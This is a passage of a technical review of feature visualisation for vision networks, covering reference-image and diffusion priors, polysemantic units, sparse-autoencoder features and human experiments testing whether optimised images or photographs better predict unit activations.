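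Choosing references from one cluster avoids this blend. *VITAL* divides the photographs in each of three classes into ten clusters and makes a picture from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. On a t-SNE map, the pictures spread over different parts of the class. Someone still has to choose the clusters, and for hidden units the top patches may already omit a weaker facet.

Which reference photographs are used matters more than how many. With five photographs per class, the FID was 40.3 and CLIP recognised 57.6% of the images. With 50, the FID rose to 58.8 and CLIP recognised 66.6%. Using 100 made little further difference. Averaging more photographs may make the result more typical of the class but less like any individual photograph.

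The researchers also added photographs from other classes to the references. Adding twenty lowered CLIP's recognition from 66.6% to 47.3% and raised the FID to 113.3, yet the network still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. The network's accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect references that don't belong.

### Starting from a photograph or a prompt

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts optimisation from a single photograph instead of averaging many, and strengthens whatever activates the chosen feature. It combines image coordinates, random transformations and regularisers to produce a picture that resembles both the starting photograph and the feature. This picture can therefore help explain why the feature responded to that photograph, which a picture optimised from noise can't do.

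Optimisation that starts from a photograph still needs a prior to keep the result natural. Without one, it easily produces an adversarial example, such as an almost unchanged photograph of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich". The paper reports that its accentuated images activate the feature through a natural circuit, meaning the earlier units that normally process such images. If so, this is more useful evidence than a realistic appearance, because adversarial examples look realistic too. The evidence applies to the chosen photograph, though, and another photograph may reveal a different facet of the feature.

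Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, provide a much stronger prior. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion fixed and searches for a text prompt that makes it produce an image that activates a unit. For a hidden unit the search maximises the activation, and for an output unit it maximises the logarithm of the class probability. The logarithm helps at the start of a run, when the probability is still small. At a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the logarithm is a thousand times larger than the gradient of the probability.

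A prompt is easy to read, but it limits the search to things that a few words can describe to Stable Diffusion. A unit tuned to one unusual texture may have no suitable prompt. *FeatInv* (2025) avoids words by using a diffusion model to map a network's internal features back to images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski instead visualised features of the diffusion model itself.

### What came from the unit?

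Fel and colleagues object that, with a learned prior, nobody can separate the network's contribution from the generator's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the optimised image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass. If one number in the generator's input code adds both, optimisation will raise that number because the mower activates the unit, and grass will appear too, even if it has no effect on the unit.

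A colour test described in the 2019 survey is the strongest evidence against a sweeping version of the objection. The researchers trained CaffeNet on photographs with their colour channels in the wrong order, BRG instead of RGB. For this network, the generator produced images in the wrong colours, even though ordinary photographs don't look like that, so the colours must have come from the network. According to the survey, the same generator can produce blurry and cut-up images, so its output isn't always realistic.

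That shows the generator can produce unrealistic images when high activation requires them, but not where a detail comes from when it has no effect on activation. If a unit responds to the parts of a pepper in any arrangement, the generator can still arrange them into a whole pepper. One could test for this by cutting the finished picture into pieces, rearranging them and measuring the activation again. If it barely falls, the original arrangement wasn't necessary. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the cuts also create new edges.

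To test whether grass is necessary to activate the unit strongly, one can replace the lawn with carpet or gravel, or repeat the optimisation with a generator trained on other photographs. If an image without grass activates the unit just as strongly, grass isn't necessary. But if the two generators learned from similar photographs, they may both add grass for that reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that the unit responds to it.

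Researchers can also use a generator to form a hypothesis and then confirm it with real photographs. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches without birds, which suggested that the network didn't need to see a bird to mention one. The researchers then tested this without the generator by removing the bird from a real photograph, and the network still described a bird.

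MACO has a much weaker prior, because an average spectrum contains no information about lawns or peppers. Its transparency mask shows where the network's gradient was strong, but not whether the fixed magnitudes influenced what appeared there. Fel and colleagues also warn that a network may rely on something that only an image with an unnatural spectrum would reveal, so even a weak prior can hide part of what a unit detects.

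### Realism is not diversity

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* set out to increase diversity, but the scores for MACO and VITAL mostly measure realism. FID depends partly on the spread of the images, so a set with too little variety gets a worse score. For a single feature with bell-shaped distributions, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation in each set. Suppose photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A set of identical images, all with the value 0, has an FID of 1. A set with the right spread but an average of 1 also has an FID of 1. The score can't tell which set lacks variety.

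The experiments also don't collect enough images of each unit to measure its facets. MACO's scores use 500 images per network, each for one of the ImageNet classes, and VITAL's scores use three random seeds per class. Most of the variety in these sets is between classes, so a method could produce the same pepper every time and still score well if its images of other classes were good.

VITAL's t-SNE maps come closer to measuring diversity within a class, but the paper doesn't turn them into a score. The researchers generated each picture from a separate cluster of reference images, so the spread on the map partly reflects how they chose the references. For a fairer test, researchers could sort a unit's photographs into facets in advance, give every method the same number of attempts without access to these groups, and use a different network to match each picture to a facet. They could then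 compare the number of facets each method covers with the number covered by an equally large set of dataset examples.

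## What if a neuron responds to unrelated things?

If the things that activate a unit have nothing in common, no single description will fit them all, however many pictures you collect. It may then be more useful to visualise something other than the unit, such as one part of its input or a combination of several units.

### Cats, foxes and cars

The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e, one of the later layers of GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* shows a single picture of this unit from ordinary optimisation, a set made with the diversity term that contains cats, foxes and cars, and dataset examples. It describes the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. A photograph of a car that activates the unit is evidence that the cars aren't just a product of the diversity term.

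In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as what the same unit responds to. Their list has cat legs instead of foxes, so descriptions differ even for a unit this well studied. They argue that the unit isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the optimised images contain details specific to each, such as whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. This is good evidence, though a shared layout could still contribute. One test would be whether two bright circles side by side, which might be eyes or headlights, activate the unit on their own.

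Some units respond to very different but related inputs. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways run through three layers and inhibit each other, then feed into units that respond to a head facing either way. The phrase "dog head" describes both facets of such a unit, whereas no similar phrase covers a cat's face and the front of a car.

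### Why would a network mix them?

Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network represent more things than it has neurons. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

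In the following invented example, three neurons represent four things. Each neuron responds to cars and to a different breed of dog. The last two columns show combinations that a later layer could compute, with negative results replaced by zero.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of all three, minus 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
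| Breed B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breed C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron in this example is polysemantic, but one combination of them responds only to cars. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives a response only to breed A, and similar subtractions pick out breeds B and C. This fails if breeds A and B appear together, because the difference is then zero and the later layer misses breed A.

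The same optimisation works for a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons, but someone has to choose the weights. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do, and that its researchers had little idea how to find meaningful ones. Anthropic (2023) cited GoogLeNet's cat-and-car neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network.

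### Splitting one channel into several

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) keep the channel but separate its inputs. They studied the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, starting with channels that matter for at least two ImageNet classes. Channel 1660, for example, matters for "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

To test whether the two classes activate a channel for the same reason, they looked at the previous layer. They estimated each earlier channel's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, then averaged over each class's training images to get one list of contributions per class. They call the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5. Channel 1660 scored 0.47, just below the threshold.

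They then replaced the channel with three new ones in an extra layer. Suppose the original computes $3a + 2b + d$, where $a$ comes from inputs important for clocks, $b$ from inputs important for cauliflowers, and $d$ from all other inputs. The new channels are:

- $3a + d$, without the cauliflower inputs;
- $2b + d$, without the clock inputs;
- $d$, the residual.

Adding the first two parts counts $d$ twice, so the network subtracts the residual to recover the original channel. Its predictions therefore stay the same, but a researcher can now optimise an image for each part.

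Hesse and colleagues used validation images to test all of the layer's channels that met their definition. The table gives each new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images | Channel for class 1 | Channel for class 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Class 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Hesse and colleagues used MACO, which fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes, to make pictures for channel 1660 before and after splitting it in two. The picture for the original channel contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. After the split, each appeared more clearly in its own picture, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock picture. The researchers suggest these patterns remained because the two new channels still share many inputs.

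The definition depends on class labels, and the method separates only two classes at a time. If a third kind of image activates the channel through the shared inputs, both new channels will respond to it. Two things can also be related even if they activate a channel through different inputs. GoogLeNet's dog-head units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads through different pathways, so this kind of test could label such a unit polysemantic if the two directions were separate classes.

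An earlier method, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), also separates a neuron's responses by the earlier units that cause them. According to Hesse and colleagues, PURE identifies which group of inputs is active for a given image but doesn't build a new channel for each group, which makes it difficult or impossible to optimise a picture for one group.

### Are the clusters real?

A clustering program will divide almost any set of patches into groups, so the groups alone don't show that a channel is polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for deciding whether the groups are real. For each channel in the last two groups of layers of a ResNet-50, they took the 50 patches with the highest activations and described each patch with 512 numbers from CLIP.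 They then divided the patches into two to five clusters and measured three things:

- **Separation ($S$).** If $a$ is a patch's average distance from the others in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, this is 0.6. $S$ is the average over all patches.
- **Agreement with labels ($Q$).** This measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
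- **Clear names ($D$).** CLIP compares each cluster's average with 1,602 phrases. $D$ is the average gap between the best and second-best match.

Each measure can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar also calculated it for 20 randomised versions of the data. If these have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a raw score $X$ becomes

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

A score no better than chance becomes 0.5. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a channel at chance on all three measures has an index of 0.125. If all three are two standard deviations above chance, the index is 0.68, but it falls to 0.39 if one of them is at chance.

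Gupta and Kumar's index was higher for a real channel from the last group than for a randomised one in 98.7% of random pairs. Separation alone distinguished the two kinds of channel perfectly, but this result is hard to reconcile with the method as described. They randomised the patches by rotating all the CLIP descriptions together, which leaves every distance unchanged, so $S$ should be about the same before and after, and $\hat{S}$ should stay near 0.5.

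The test of $Q$ is sounder because it shuffles the cluster assignments, which does break their link with the labels. The real channel ranked higher on $Q$ alone in 93.4% of comparisons, so the clusters tend to follow class labels. But this doesn't show that the clusters are unrelated, because similar things, such as two breeds of dog, can have different labels. $D$ doesn't show it either, because it measures how clearly each cluster matches a phrase without comparing phrases across clusters. Two clusters could both match "dog" best and still score well.

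For ten channels with a high index, Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into images at the point where the channel was most active. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster lowered it, as did patches from an unrelated channel. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the clusters are real causes of the activation. But patches from the other cluster are also among the channel's 50 strongest, so one might expect them to keep the activation high. They may have lowered it because they fitted their new surroundings less well, in which case the test partly measures the effect of context.

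The ranking of channels is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original. When they changed the CLIP text encoder, the correlation between the new and original $D$ scores was about 0.21. The index is therefore more useful for finding channels to inspect than for measuring how polysemantic a particular channel is. It also uses only the top patches, so it can miss things that activate the channel moderately.

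### Visualising features instead of units

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions across a whole layer, without using class labels. It approximates the layer's activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. To visualise a feature, the computer runs the usual optimisation but maximises $f_i$ instead of a unit's activation.

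Gorton applied this to a unit in layer mixed3b of GoogLeNet that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the mixed feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on feature activations. As the penalty increased, the mixed feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. How completely a unit separates therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

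The mixed4 layers, which include unit 55, are harder. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on all five, with 32 features active at a time. Some features responded to animals facing a particular way, others to parts of animals or to particular kinds of dog. The optimised images were often too abstract to interpret alone, but were usually consistent with the dataset examples, which Bozoukov drew from several levels of activation.

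Features can also still respond to unrelated things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) lists this remaining polysemanticity as a limitation of features from a network that classifies aircraft.

### Raw channels and features in Stable Diffusion

In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski made the most direct comparison. They studied one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which removes noise from an image over a series of time-steps. They optimised the image's compressed code, called a latent, because optimising pixels was about ten times slower and added more checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

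The same feature can do different things at different time-steps, so they first found up to three time-steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active features. They then generated a starting picture by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the network generates an image. For a raw channel, they strengthened that channel alone. They optimised the starting picture's latent, which the decoder turns into pixels, with penalties to keep it within the decoder's normal input range. In some runs they also added the amount of noise that the network expects at that time-step.

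The table shows their four main cases. A dash means that the paper gives no clear figure or description.

| Target | Optimised images | Dataset examples | Highest activation | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | Dogs, cats and bears | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two | – | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
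| Feature 9984 | Diagonal strokes | Varied subjects along the same diagonal | 10.6 | Maximum of 3–4 |
| Feature 10331 | Human figures at two of three time-steps | Human figures in several styles | 6.7 | – |

Optimisation raised raw channel 25's activation to almost three times the top of the normal range, but produced only a mixture of animal parts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that it had found an adversarial maximum of a polysemantic channel. Very high activation alone can't explain the mixture, because feature 9984 exceeded its normal maximum by nearly as large a factor and its pictures stayed readable. Channel 25 is a less clear example of polysemanticity than unit 55, since "animal" describes all its dataset examples.

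Feature 9984 is the best example of why optimisation is useful. Its dataset examples share no object or texture, so a viewer could easily miss that they are all arranged along a diagonal. The optimised images had strokes running from top left to bottom right at every time-step tested and from different random starts. Steering didn't produce a consistent diagonal, which suggests the strokes came from the optimisation rather than the starting picture.

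The method itself may favour diagonals, because two other features, 14 and 15, also produced diagonal structures while the researchers were choosing their settings. One could test whether the direction of the diagonal matters to feature 9984 by mirroring its dataset examples, which reverses the diagonal but keeps the same objects, and checking whether the activation falls sharply.

Both versions collapsed into noise without the starting picture, but it can also leave traces in the result. In one test, a house-like shape appeared for several unrelated channels because their starting pictures used the same random seed. At the third time-step for feature 10331, the optimised images were plain and resembled the steered picture.

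The settings also changed what some features appeared to represent. The image for feature 14 first looked like a muddy crowd, but with stronger random transformations it showed cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the optimisation escaped a poor local maximum, or possibly found a different facet of the feature. They chose the settings by eye, partly for how clear the pictures looked, so a clear picture is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the settings in advance.

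The researchers conclude that sparse-autoencoder features are much easier to interpret than raw channels. Their examples support this, but the study covers one layer of one fine-tuned model. They judged the results by eye and presented selected cases, mostly from outside the 30 channels and 30 features they had used to calibrate the method. They don't report what proportion of features gave readable pictures. The final steering strengths and regularisers also differed between the channel and feature versions, so the autoencoder isn't the only difference between them.

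Steering was uninformative in this study, but it may work better when the output is words. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision network a blank white image, artificially activates one feature, and has a language model describe the result. The blank image contains no objects that could confound the description. Unlike optimisation, which finds images that activate a feature, steering shows what the feature causes later in the network.

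### Does splitting remove the variety?

Channel 1660 responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. Splitting it gives two new channels, one for each. Their pictures together still show clocks and cauliflowers, but the viewer now knows which inputs cause which response.

A sparse autoencoder can also remove repetition. In the example with three neurons, each neuron's pictures show a different breed of dog and a car, so cars appear in three sets. If those four things were separate features, each would have its own set of pictures. Cars would appear in only one, so nobody would have to work out that the cars in three sets are the same.

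Some variety should remain within a feature. Flovik found a feature in a ResNet-18 whose top images included churches and petrol pumps, all with tower-like shapes. Because they share this shape, they are two facets of one feature. Reducing the feature's influence made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, so a feature can matter more for recognising one facet than another.

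Splitting too finely can hide what a unit does. Separating left-facing from right-facing dog heads would give two consistent sets of pictures, but would obscure the fact that the network had combined them. Likewise, splitting a phase-invariant unit, which responds to stripes regardless of their position, would produce several units that each respond to stripes in one position. A split can therefore be a poor one even if each set has a single visual theme.

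The original unit also still affects later layers. They receive a single number from unit 55, whether a cat or a car produced it, and combine it with the outputs of other units. A sparse autoencoder describes these combinations only approximately, and its features are not parts of the original network. Visualising a car feature is a sensible way to learn how layer mixed4e represents cars, but predicting which images would be affected by deleting unit 55 requires knowing everything that activates it, including both cats and cars.

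## Which images better predict what a neuron will do?

A picture of a unit is useful if it helps someone predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people pictures of a unit and asking which of two new images activates it more. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did in the original version of the test, but not in a later version that asked about causes.

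### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. The test used channels of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), with each channel's activations averaged over all positions. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one from those that activated the channel most and one from those that activated it least, and had to pick the one that activated it more.

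The two photographs appeared beside reference images, nine that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as weakly as possible. The references were either photographs or images optimised with the 2017 recipe. A control condition had no reference images. The researchers measured activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the weakest images weren't all tied at zero.

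Ten people took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references, in 82% with optimised images, and in about half without references. When they were right, they were more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with optimised images.

Guessing gives 50%, so these percentages look closer together than they are. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is

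$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1$$

By this rough measure, people knew the answer in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with optimised images.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many reference images people saw. The table compares the smallest and largest displays. The last column repeats the results of the first experiment, which used only the largest display.

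| References | One strong image | Nine strong and nine weak | Same display, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73% | 91% | 92% |
| Optimised images | 64% | 72% | 82% |

Photographs also did better in the two intermediate displays, which had nine strong images alone or one strong and one weak. Extra references helped with both kinds of picture, but more with photographs. With the largest display, the gap was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other, and almost all of that difference came from a change in the score for optimised images. The participants and many of the channels differed between the experiments, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

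Ten of the 23 people had experience with convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues had expected them to do better than the other 13, but found no significant difference. With such small groups, they could have missed a modest advantage. Both groups did better with photographs.

Published articles often show the channels with the clearest pictures, so the researchers also checked whether choosing channels at random had put optimised images at a disadvantage. They or the 2017 article had picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these nine, but they still predicted more accurately with photographs than with optimised images.

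The more helpful kind of image differed between channels. For one channel in layer 4d, nine of ten people answered correctly with photographs, but only four did with optimised images. For a channel in layer 5b, four were right with photographs and nine with optimised images. In both cases, the less helpful images seemed to the researchers too varied for people to see what they had in common.

Another channel, in layer 3a, seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The researchers were surprised that this was so clear in the photographs and so unclear in the optimised images. However, seven people answered correctly with the optimised images, compared with eight with the photographs. The researchers suspected that the diversity term, and settings that nobody had tuned for early layers, made the optimised images there worse than they could have been.

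### Do natural test images favour natural references?

Both images in every trial were photographs from the same collection as the natural references, and the stronger one was near the top of the same ranking. One could object that this gave the natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural test images are the right ones to use. They add that supporters of optimised images have claimed that these images show more precisely what a unit detects because they are free from the limits of photographs. If so, the optimised images should have helped here too.

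This is a good defence of the task, but it doesn't explain why people predicted better with photographs. The photographs may have given them a better idea of what the channel detects, or they may have relied on confounders, such as the branches under most photographed birds. If birds and branches also appear together in the test photographs, a person can choose correctly by looking for a branch, without understanding that the channel responds to birds.

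The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly any meaningful shapes. They therefore had no simple way to compare the two kinds of image at equal activation.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

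A better test of causes is to change the image and ask how the activation changes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

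A branch is less help in this task because both copies come from the same photograph. A person has to decide whether covering the bird or covering the branch would reduce the activation more. If optimised images isolate what causes a response, they should help people do this task well.

The experiment used 18 channels from the earlier study. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw different references:

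- nine optimised images, made with the diversity term;
- the nine most activating photographs;
- five photographs and four optimised images;
- nine photographs, blurred except for the square patch that activated the channel most;
- no references.

People without references were right 60% of the time. Those with optimised images reached 67%, and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The photographs had lost their advantage, but optimised images did not do significantly better than them. Showing both kinds together, as researchers often do, gave no advantage either.

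The photographs' advantage probably didn't disappear because online participants were careless. Zimmermann and colleagues first repeated the earlier task online with some of the original channels, and photographs again had the advantage. Two of the researchers also did the occlusion task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

Simple rules that use no references did nearly as well as people with references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area. References therefore improved accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points over assuming that units respond to prominent objects or to detailed areas.

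The photographs may have lost their lead because much of it came from confounders, which are less useful in this task. Or the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since even the best group scored only 7 points above people who saw no references. A large square often covers several things, and sometimes the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation, which suggests that some trials had no clearly visible answer. The experiment is good evidence against a large causal advantage for optimised images, but it can't rule out a small advantage for either kind of image.

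### Do more realistic optimised images help?

MACO, which keeps an image's Fourier magnitudes at natural values, was designed to give clearer pictures of large networks. Fel and colleagues tested it with a similar occlusion task on output units of VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for the analysis. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in all three networks.

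The participants saw four images made with the 2017 method, four made with MACO, or none. One MACO group saw the images with the mask that hides unimportant areas, and another saw them without it.

In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers followed the earlier study and put the second square where the activation stayed highest, which was often the background. An output unit usually responds to a whole object, so participants could simply choose the copy in which the object was visible. Those without any pictures were right 83% of the time. In the main study, the researchers instead put the second square over another object or a different part of the same one.

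The statistical model gives each group's result as a difference in log-odds. Odds are the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so 60% correct means odds of 1.5. Compared with no pictures, MACO's images raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. With the mask, they raised the log-odds by 0.43 more than the 2017 method did, so the 2017 method's gain over no pictures was 0.69 − 0.43 = 0.26. The last column of the table shows what these differences would mean for someone who scores 60% without pictures, a figure chosen only for illustration.

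| Pictures | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the 2017 method and than no pictures, with no significant difference between the two versions. The 2017 method was not significantly better than no pictures here, although it had been in the 2021 experiment, but its estimated benefit was small and similar in both studies. The rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment multiplied the odds by about 1.35, very close to the 1.3 here.

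Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models. People found the vision transformer harder than the other two networks whichever pictures they saw. The chosen statistical model assumes that MACO's advantage is the same in every network, but a version without this assumption fitted almost equally well. The study is therefore stronger evidence of an average benefit across the three networks than of how that benefit changes with depth.

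The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO's images are more helpful than dataset examples. All the units were output units, for which photographs of the class are an obvious alternative. A useful follow-up would repeat the comparison on hidden units, with photographs as a fifth condition.

### Newer networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the original task of choosing between two photographs and extended it to 767 units in nine networks. The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. Some networks had trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, and others on 400 million images with captions. About 30 people judged each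 unit.

Their accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. It was lower with optimised images for every network that had them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because they thought that no method was generally accepted and that one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure was hard to justify.

Newer networks were no easier to understand. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then. With optimised images, people's accuracy tended to be lower for networks that were better at classifying photographs.

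Optimised images helped people predict neurons' responses much more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as one would expect if adversarial training makes the images less noisy. Photographs still helped more, so noise can't be the only reason optimised images do worse.

The most important result for prediction is that accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder. In the original version, the two test photographs come from opposite ends of the unit's ranking. For two ResNet-50 networks, one of them trained with captions, the researchers kept the same reference images but took test images from the 99th percentile of activations, which is around the 500th strongest in a collection of 50,000 photographs. Accuracy dropped a lot with photographs as references and was close to chance with optimised images. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th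 and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test optimised images at those two percentiles because the scores were already so low.

Reference images that help people recognise the most extreme photographs may therefore be poor guides to slightly less extreme ones. Some units that people found easy in the original task also became hard, so a good score on that task doesn't guarantee that people can predict a unit's behaviour more generally.

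Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. It would be unfair if a small group of extreme photographs activated the unit for one reason and the rest activated it for another, because nobody could predict the second group from references that show only the first. They looked for such a separation in the activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they argue that the test images probably reflect the same kind of behaviour in the unit as the references.

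A single peak is weak evidence for this, though. In the earlier invented unit, activations are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.0 for facet A and from 0.7 to 0.9 for facet B. This puts 500 photographs between 0.7 and 0.8, 1,000 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 500 above 0.9. The activations form one peak although the unit has two facets.

The top nine photographs all show A, so someone might learn A perfectly from them but have to guess about B. That person would be right every time for test images above 0.9, but only 75% of the time between 0.8 and 0.9, where half the photographs show B. Between 0.7 and 0.8 they would be guessing every time. Missing facets could therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy. Part of it could also have a simpler explanation, since weaker photographs may contain fainter or smaller versions of whatever activates the unit.

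### The effect of diversity remains untested

If missing facets cause some of these errors, a more varied set of references should reduce them. None of these experiments tests this directly, because none compares sets of references that differ only in diversity.

Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term whenever they showed more than one optimised image of the same kind, so their comparison of one reference image with nine changed both the number of images and whether the term was used. The 2021 occlusion experiment always used the term for its optimised images. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers adjusted the term's strength separately for different units so that the images would reach comparable activations, but they did not compare people's performance at different strengths. Fel and colleagues always showed four images and compared methods, not degrees of diversity.

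The original task could hardly have shown a benefit from diverse references. For the invented unit, every top-ranked test photograph shows facet A. Nine references showing A would prepare a person at least as well as five of A and four of B, which might confuse them. Borowski and colleagues' impression that varied references made channels harder to judge may therefore apply only to the photographs in that test, and it isn't evidence that variety is useless for understanding a unit.

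A fair experiment would choose units with known facets and take test images from every facet, at several levels of activation. Four groups would each see nine images: optimised images made with the diversity term, optimised images made without it, the top photographs, or photographs from different clusters. If diversity helps, the gain should appear mainly on test images of facets that the less diverse sets leave out.

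Such experiments are expensive to run with people. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could build automatic substitutes for human participants. By 2026, Gu and colleagues were giving a language model a similar choice between two images. This makes large comparisons easier, but a language model may do badly on different units than people do, so its scores need to be checked against theirs.

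### Do optimised images activate the same units as photographs?

Another way to test optimised images is to compare the activations they produce inside the network with those produced by photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reasoned that an image that explains how a network processes photographs of cats should activate roughly the same earlier units as those photographs do. They used the 2017 method to optimise images for the output units of Inception V1, and made the comparison in every layer.

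Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, it ranks the activations in a layer from weakest to strongest, then measures how well two images' rankings agree. Two photographs of anything at all may have fairly similar rankings, so the researchers rescaled the result:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{optimised}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{optimised}}$ is the average similarity between a class's optimised image and photographs of that class. The other two terms are the average similarity between photographs of the same class and the average similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if the three values were 0.42, 0.60 and 0.40, $S$ would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. $S = 1$ means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and $S = 0$ means it resembles them no more than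 photographs of other classes do.

$S$ was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers. In those layers, the activations for an optimised image of a cat differed from those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

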